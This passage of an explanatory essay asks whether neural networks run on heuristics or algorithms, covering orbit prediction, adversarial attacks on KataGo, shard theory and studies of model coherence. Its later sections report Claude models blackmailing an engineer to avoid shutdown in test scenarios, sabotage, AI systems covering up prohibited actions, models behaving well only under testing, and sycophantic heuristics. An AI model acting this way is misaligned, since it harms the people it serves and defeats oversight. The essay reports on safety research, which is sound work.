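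Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it uses separate heuristics for each task. This describes its behaviour, since they did not identify the heuristics inside it. The strange formulas also come from a network that had been trained further on forces, so they may not be what it used to predict orbits.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones, and it never learned their order accurately. Calculating a force from distances is very hard without an accurate representation of distance.

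Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to tolerate its own errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with only two, the reverse was true.

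Two positions are enough for Newton's method because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse to the past orbit, so it has to use something like this formula. Fitting an ellipse works well with 100 positions and is less sensitive to errors, and the network given that many made better predictions.

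A network that has not learned Newton's law may still have learned Kepler's ellipses rather than a jumble of heuristics. Kepler's ellipses describe orbits consistently and compactly, but they would not help much with other problems about forces. Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the task, and their probes show what information the networks contain, not whether the networks use it.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

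Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a neural network with a hand-written search, as Leela does in chess. It plays far better than any human but has trouble with groups that form a ring.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program to beat KataGo. The program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the program's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to do this without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. KataGo could still lose even with up to 10 million search visits per move.

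A possible explanation is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. If it counts the empty points around a group this way, the method would work for a line of stones or a group with branches, but in a ring the count could go all the way round and include the same points twice. The network would then overestimate the group's safety. This rule could still work in almost every ordinary game, because large rings in danger of capture are rare.

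The weakness is good evidence that very strong play can depend on something that fails in unusual positions, and that a search can inherit the faults of the network it relies on. It does not provide a full explanation in terms of heuristics, because the double-counting rule is only a guess. Researchers found the failure by training an opponent to look for it rather than by predicting it from rules they had identified.

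KataGo's developer tried to correct the weakness by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added positions from this attacker too, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The rings in its games were larger and more oblong than the original ones. The extra training helped, since these win rates are lower than those against the undefended program. But KataGo had not learned a general way to judge rings, even though humans find all these positions easy.

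### Do brains also work by fitting examples?

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct Fit to Nature* that brains and artificial networks succeed in much the same way and that neither usually needs compact rules. They use the term "ideal fit" for what scientists look for, a simple rule with few parameters, such as the law of gravity. A system with a vast number of parameters can instead fit a huge set of examples directly and handle a new case by interpolating between similar ones.

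For example, someone might know the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 but not the rule for squaring. To estimate the square of 3.5, they could take the point halfway between 9 and 16, which gives 12.5, close to the correct answer of 12.25. To estimate the square of 20, they could continue the line from 81 to 100, which gives 290 instead of 400. Learning more squares between 1 and 10 would improve the first estimate but barely help with the second.

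Hasson and his co-authors compare this process to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding them. They argue that everyday experience is so dense and varied that most of what a brain encounters is similar to something it has encountered before. Psychologists may look for a simple rule behind face recognition, for instance, when there may not be one.

The argument explains why the shortest-route taxi network fails after a detour and why training on more varied examples helps. But the random-route network also learned from an enormous number of examples, and it learned an accurate map. Fitting examples closely can therefore produce a compact structure when such a structure fits them well.

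Deciding what counts as interpolation is also difficult. When each case is a single number, it is obvious whether a new case lies between old ones, but a case made up of thousands of numbers, such as a photograph, almost never does in the strict sense, because the number of random examples needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Real photographs are far from random, so defenders can say that photographs vary in relatively few important ways. To predict where a network will fail, though, they would have to say what those ways are, and few people would have picked out rings of stones before the attacks on KataGo.

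Animals also do some things well with very little experience. The spiders Zador mentions can hunt as soon as they are born. Evolution could have done the fitting in advance, but a genome is too small to store many examples, so it must contain something more compact. People can go beyond their experience too, since anyone who learns the rule for squaring can find the square of 20. Hasson and his co-authors accept this, and suggest that the ability rests on a much larger foundation of direct fitting.

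### What about larger models?

Llama3-70B, from 2024, is the largest model in which any of these studies identified the rules. As in the smaller models, switching off the relevant neurons reduced its accuracy at arithmetic much more than switching off other neurons, so the rules can persist in a model with 70 billion parameters.

In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues also tested larger language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1. This resembles the taxi results and has the same weakness as evidence, because the test cannot distinguish a model with no consistent picture of the seats from one that has such a picture but sometimes fails to use it.

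Little is known about the strongest current models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, says that methods for explaining networks have fallen behind what the networks can do, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Current models can also write out a sum column by column, following the ordinary method for addition, though heuristics may still produce each digit.

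### When a set of rules is an algorithm

A commenter on the Othello report pointed out that any fast parallel calculation can look like a collection of unrelated rules. In binary addition, for example, a column passes on a carry if it contains two 1s, or if it contains one 1 and receives a carry from the column to its right. People work through the columns in order, but a circuit can save time by checking every possible source of each carry at once. One of its rules might be "if column 2 contains two 1s and columns 3 and 4 contain at least one 1 each, carry a 1 into column 5".

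For numbers with eight columns, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 rules. One sentence generates them all, though a researcher who found them in a network might reasonably describe them as a bag of heuristics. The sentence is "a column with two 1s sends a carry to the column on its left, and the carry continues left for as long as each column it reaches contains at least one 1". It also generates the rules for 9 columns or 900. Computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can produce the circuit for every size. Without this condition, a separate list of answers for each size would also count as an algorithm.

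Some of Othello-GPT's rules may belong to a family that one sentence can describe. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* studies rules that all have the same form, in which a certain number of discs flip in a certain direction before a disc of the other colour ends the line. That description covers every square, direction and number. A programmer could write the rules from it, but a network trained by gradient descent has to learn them from examples. The network could therefore lack a few rules that rarely matter, and the description would not show which rules were missing.

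A set of heuristics can be an algorithm if a short description generates all of them and the network has the complete set. Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles would provide such a description for addition, but none is known for the ranges and digit patterns that Nikankin and colleagues found. If a short description exists but the network lacks some of the rules, it will tend to fail on the same kinds of input every time, and more training on familiar inputs will not help. If the network has all the rules but applies them unreliably, as the taxi network does when it loses track of the current location, strengthening its existing signals can correct some of the errors.

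## Do many heuristics add up to a goal?

A network that works by heuristics can still act as if it had a goal when most of those heuristics push towards the same outcome. This matters for safety because a system that works steadily towards a bad outcome is dangerous even if nobody can find a goal stored inside it. If the heuristics favour different outcomes, the system may still do harm, but probably in a less organised way.

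### Values built from rewards

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people come to have values. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting inclination to spend time with friends and cheer them up.

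A child's liking for juice could develop in the same way. At first, the reward from the sweet taste mainly strengthens a rule to grab any juice within reach. Once the child knows that juice comes from the fridge, the reward also strengthens the thought of opening the fridge. A few years later, the child may ask a parent to put juice on the shopping list. The original heuristic now gives the child a goal to plan for, though only in situations that bring juice to mind.

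The same child also learns to seek a parent's approval, and may take the juice when alone but ask first when the parent is watching. Shard theory explains this as two dispositions whose strength depends on the situation.

Shard theory depends on the comparison between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes the theory as focusing on what the two have in common. If the comparison holds, reinforcement learning should give a network several context-dependent dispositions rather than one learned objective. Leela's look-ahead and its preference for safe moves, which compete to determine its choice, fit this description fairly well.

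*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with research on human learning. The theory fits conditioning, in which people and animals learn responses to particular cues. But it leaves out "top-down" influences, which may make values less dependent on the situation in which a person learned them. For example, someone who finds out that they have a nut allergy will avoid nuts at home, in restaurants and on planes, without needing a bad experience in each place.

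### Do conflicting dispositions settle into one goal?

A common objection is that conflicts between dispositions are wasteful, so capable agents will get rid of them. Suppose one disposition makes a person pay £20 to join a gym every January, and another makes them pay £20 to cancel every March. After five years, they have spent £200 and are no fitter. A sufficiently capable agent would notice the pattern and stop it. Training and competition would also favour agents that waste less, so eventually each would behave as if it had a single goal.

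One reply is that an agent can resolve its conflicts without giving up any of its values. According to the Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory*, shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough for researchers to model them as negotiating with one another. A person who cares about friends and about writing a novel might similarly settle on a timetable. If F is the hours they spend with friends and W the hours they spend writing, they might behave as if they were maximising

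3√F + 2√W

Suppose a person values both writing and time with friends, and the best split of their 13 free hours a week is nine hours with friends and four writing. They act on a single formula and never waste an hour on indecision, but the formula includes both values. So even if capable agents become coherent, one drive need not take over.

The result of such a compromise would depend on which dispositions were active when the agent made it. If an AI system had learned to be honest in conversations but not while planning long tasks, a policy it settled on while planning might give honesty little weight. Removing conflicts also takes effort, and an agent that already achieves most of its aims may have better uses for its time. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect fewer obvious conflicts in more capable systems, but a weaker reason to expect a single simple goal.

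### Are more intelligent things less coherent?

In 2023, the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein proposed that greater intelligence tends to make behaviour less coherent, and called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence". People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they often sabotage themselves and change their minds about what they want. He questioned the assumption that AI systems will become more coherent as they become more intelligent.

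To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both, without telling them what the hypothesis was. Four of them listed 60 things to compare, including living things, famous people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people, one of whom had also made a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

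The raters judged more intelligent living things, organisations and machine learning models to be less coherent. They also judged the models to be much less coherent than living things of similar intelligence. They mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot and its results as suggestive.

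Critics pointed out that the choice of organisations alone could have produced the pattern. This could happen if intelligence and coherence were unrelated, and an organisation became well known by having a high level of at least one.

| Intelligence | Coherence | Well known? |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes |
| High | Low | Yes |
| Low | High | Yes |
| Low | Low | No |

If all four types are equally common, every well-known organisation with low intelligence is coherent, but only half of those with high intelligence are. Intelligence and coherence would therefore be negatively related among well-known organisations, even though they are unrelated among organisations in general. This explanation works less well for animals and plants, since intelligence and coherence are not why people know about oak trees.

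A bigger problem is that raters had to judge "coherence" by two standards, whether a thing's behaviour fits a single goal and whether it avoids undermining itself. A person with six unrelated hobbies does badly on the first without necessarily failing the second. Raters may also have called something coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe. For example, a male jewel beetle seems to have the single goal of mating, but it also tries to mate with beer bottles, which suggests that it is only following a few fixed responses.

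A less coherent system would not necessarily be less dangerous either. Humans kill huge numbers of amoebas when they clean their kitchens, however coherent the amoebas are. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that more intelligent things might be both less coherent and more effective. He suggested that effectiveness is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent that coherently applies 50% of a capability of 100 would then be more effective, at 50, than one that applies 90% of a capability of 10, at 9.

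### Measuring how consistently models fail

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

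For programming tasks, they calculated it from unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. If a model's code passes a test in a fraction p of attempts, the error for that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose a task has four tests and a model tries it ten times.

| Test | Attempts passed | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
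| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.315 | 0.085 |

The error-incoherence is 0.085 ÷ 0.4 = 0.21, so about a fifth of the error comes from inconsistency. Most of the rest comes from test B, which the model fails every time.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all recent models in summer 2025. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was extreme, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

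Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. Difficulty therefore can't fully explain the incoherence, but the result doesn't prove that long reasoning causes it. A model may write more on attempts where it happens to be unsure.

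On easy general knowledge questions, error-incoherence was lower in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser step by step as it moved towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

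### Did the study overstate its case?

A critical response, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accepts that the paper could honestly have reported the result for longer tasks, but objects to the paper's claims about model size and future AI. In most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased with model size. In the Gemma3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of general knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

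The critic's main complaint was that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". Under this definition, a broken model is perfectly coherent if it always gives the same answer, and a model can be highly incoherent even if it almost never makes a mistake.

For a single unit test, error-incoherence is p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p, the pass rate. A model that fails a safety test in one run out of 100 therefore scores 0.99, even if it carries out the same harmful plan every time it fails. The measure tracks how predictable failure is from one attempt to the next, so it can't show whether a particular failure serves a goal.

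The critic also argued that the paper leaves out models that behave well during testing so they can misbehave later. The few errors such a model makes in tests could be random even if its real goal never changed. Imitating an optimiser badly, as the smallest transformers did, is not the same as having a different goal.

A reply on the paper's behalf agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and the result for longer tasks their most robust finding.

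One commenter defended the study's relevance by arguing that we would expect a very capable system with the wrong goal to fail in the same way repeatedly, because it could reliably achieve that goal. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system does not fit this description, although the commenter called the evidence extremely weak. Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour is sometimes best. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors has to choose at random, and a good writer does not produce the same story every time.

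### Models that can work for a day

Models have become much better at long tasks since summer 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

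Suppose a task consists of one-minute steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. To have a 50% chance of finishing an hour-long task, a model needs a 98.9% chance of getting each of the 60 steps right. For a 27-hour task, which has 1,620 steps, it needs a 99.96% chance per step, so uncorrected mistakes have to be about 27 times rarer. Models could achieve this by making fewer mistakes or by correcting more of them.

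METR's result counts strongly against the idea that more capable models are worse at sticking to a task. It is compatible with the error-incoherence result, because a model can make far fewer errors while a larger share of the remaining errors are inconsistent. METR's result also doesn't show whether a model has lasting goals of its own, because the instructions set the goal of each task. A model that works on one program for a day may work just as steadily on a completely different one the next.

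The improvement is also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is much easier for training to reward a correct program than a good choice of research question. If shard theory is right, abilities and dispositions should develop most where the rewards are clearest.

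### How far does good behaviour spread?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether a disposition that a model learns in one kind of situation affects what it does in others. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios, including one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. That training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, but in the scenarios the model acted by itself and used tools such as email. Its good behaviour in conversations did not carry over reliably, much as shard theory would predict for a disposition that depends on context. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

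Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of extra training for Sonnet 4 by testing the resulting models on scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
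| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples were the most efficient training data, although they were the least like the test. In them, the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to give a thoughtful answer. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the reasoning was crucial, since misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

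In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of training on the constitution also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that a trained disposition can be broad if the model learns reasons that apply in many situations. This resembles the top-down influence that ErisApprentice thought shard theory left out, as when learning one fact about an allergy changes what a person eats everywhere. However, the researchers do not fully understand why their methods work. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

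A more recent assessment from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned cases where Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

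The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training has broad effects, while Lindsey described what often happens in practice. Neither suggests that a few good examples will reliably give a model a single value that governs everything it does.

### What each picture means for alignment

If a network had one objective and a general search procedure that used it, researchers might be able to correct the network directly, an idea Wentworth calls "retarget the search". They would find where the search takes in its goal, find the network's own concept of what people want it to do, and connect the two, leaving the search procedure itself unchanged.

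This method would be very powerful, but it requires three conditions. The goal has to be separate from the search, researchers have to identify the right concept precisely, and the rest of the network has to act on what the search finds. The Sokoban network fails the first condition because its objective is built into the same kernels that extend its routes. Leela fails the last when its preference for safety overrides a winning line it has found. In a language model, a goal that comes from the user's request is easy to replace, but replacing it doesn't change which requests the model is disposed to accept.

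Some research teams have also scaled back their aim of reading networks completely. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains that Google DeepMind's team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now looks for misaligned thinking that models do not put into words and investigates what caused particular incidents. This work can be useful even if researchers do not find a central goal.

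If behaviour comes from distributed heuristics, there is no single place to look for a goal, and the best precautions depend on how the heuristics fail. Inconsistent failures are easier to reduce than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, averaging three answers reduces the variance to 0.1 and halves the total error. Averaging does not work for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, so developers would need to check those beforehand.

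Averaging also doesn't remove the error when heuristics all err in the same direction. If 100 decisions each contain an independent random error of size 1, the errors typically add up to about 10, because many cancel out. If each decision instead has an error of 0.5 in the same direction, the errors add up to 50.

Rewards can easily produce heuristics that push behaviour in the same direction. A chatbot rewarded for answers that users like could learn separate heuristics for praising their work, agreeing with their opinions and playing down bad news. Together these would consistently push its answers towards winning approval at the expense of the truth, even if the chatbot never planned how to win it. Hägele and colleagues make the related point that as models become more capable, they may make fewer random errors and follow the training objective more closely, so most of the remaining harm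 would come from the difference between that objective and what the developers intended.

Developers could check whether a model's heuristics favour the same outcome by testing it in many different situations and seeing whether its mistakes benefit the same thing. They would have to keep some of those situations out of training. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios very similar to their test. Misbehaviour on the test fell, but separate audits showed no improvement, so a developer relying on the test alone would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.
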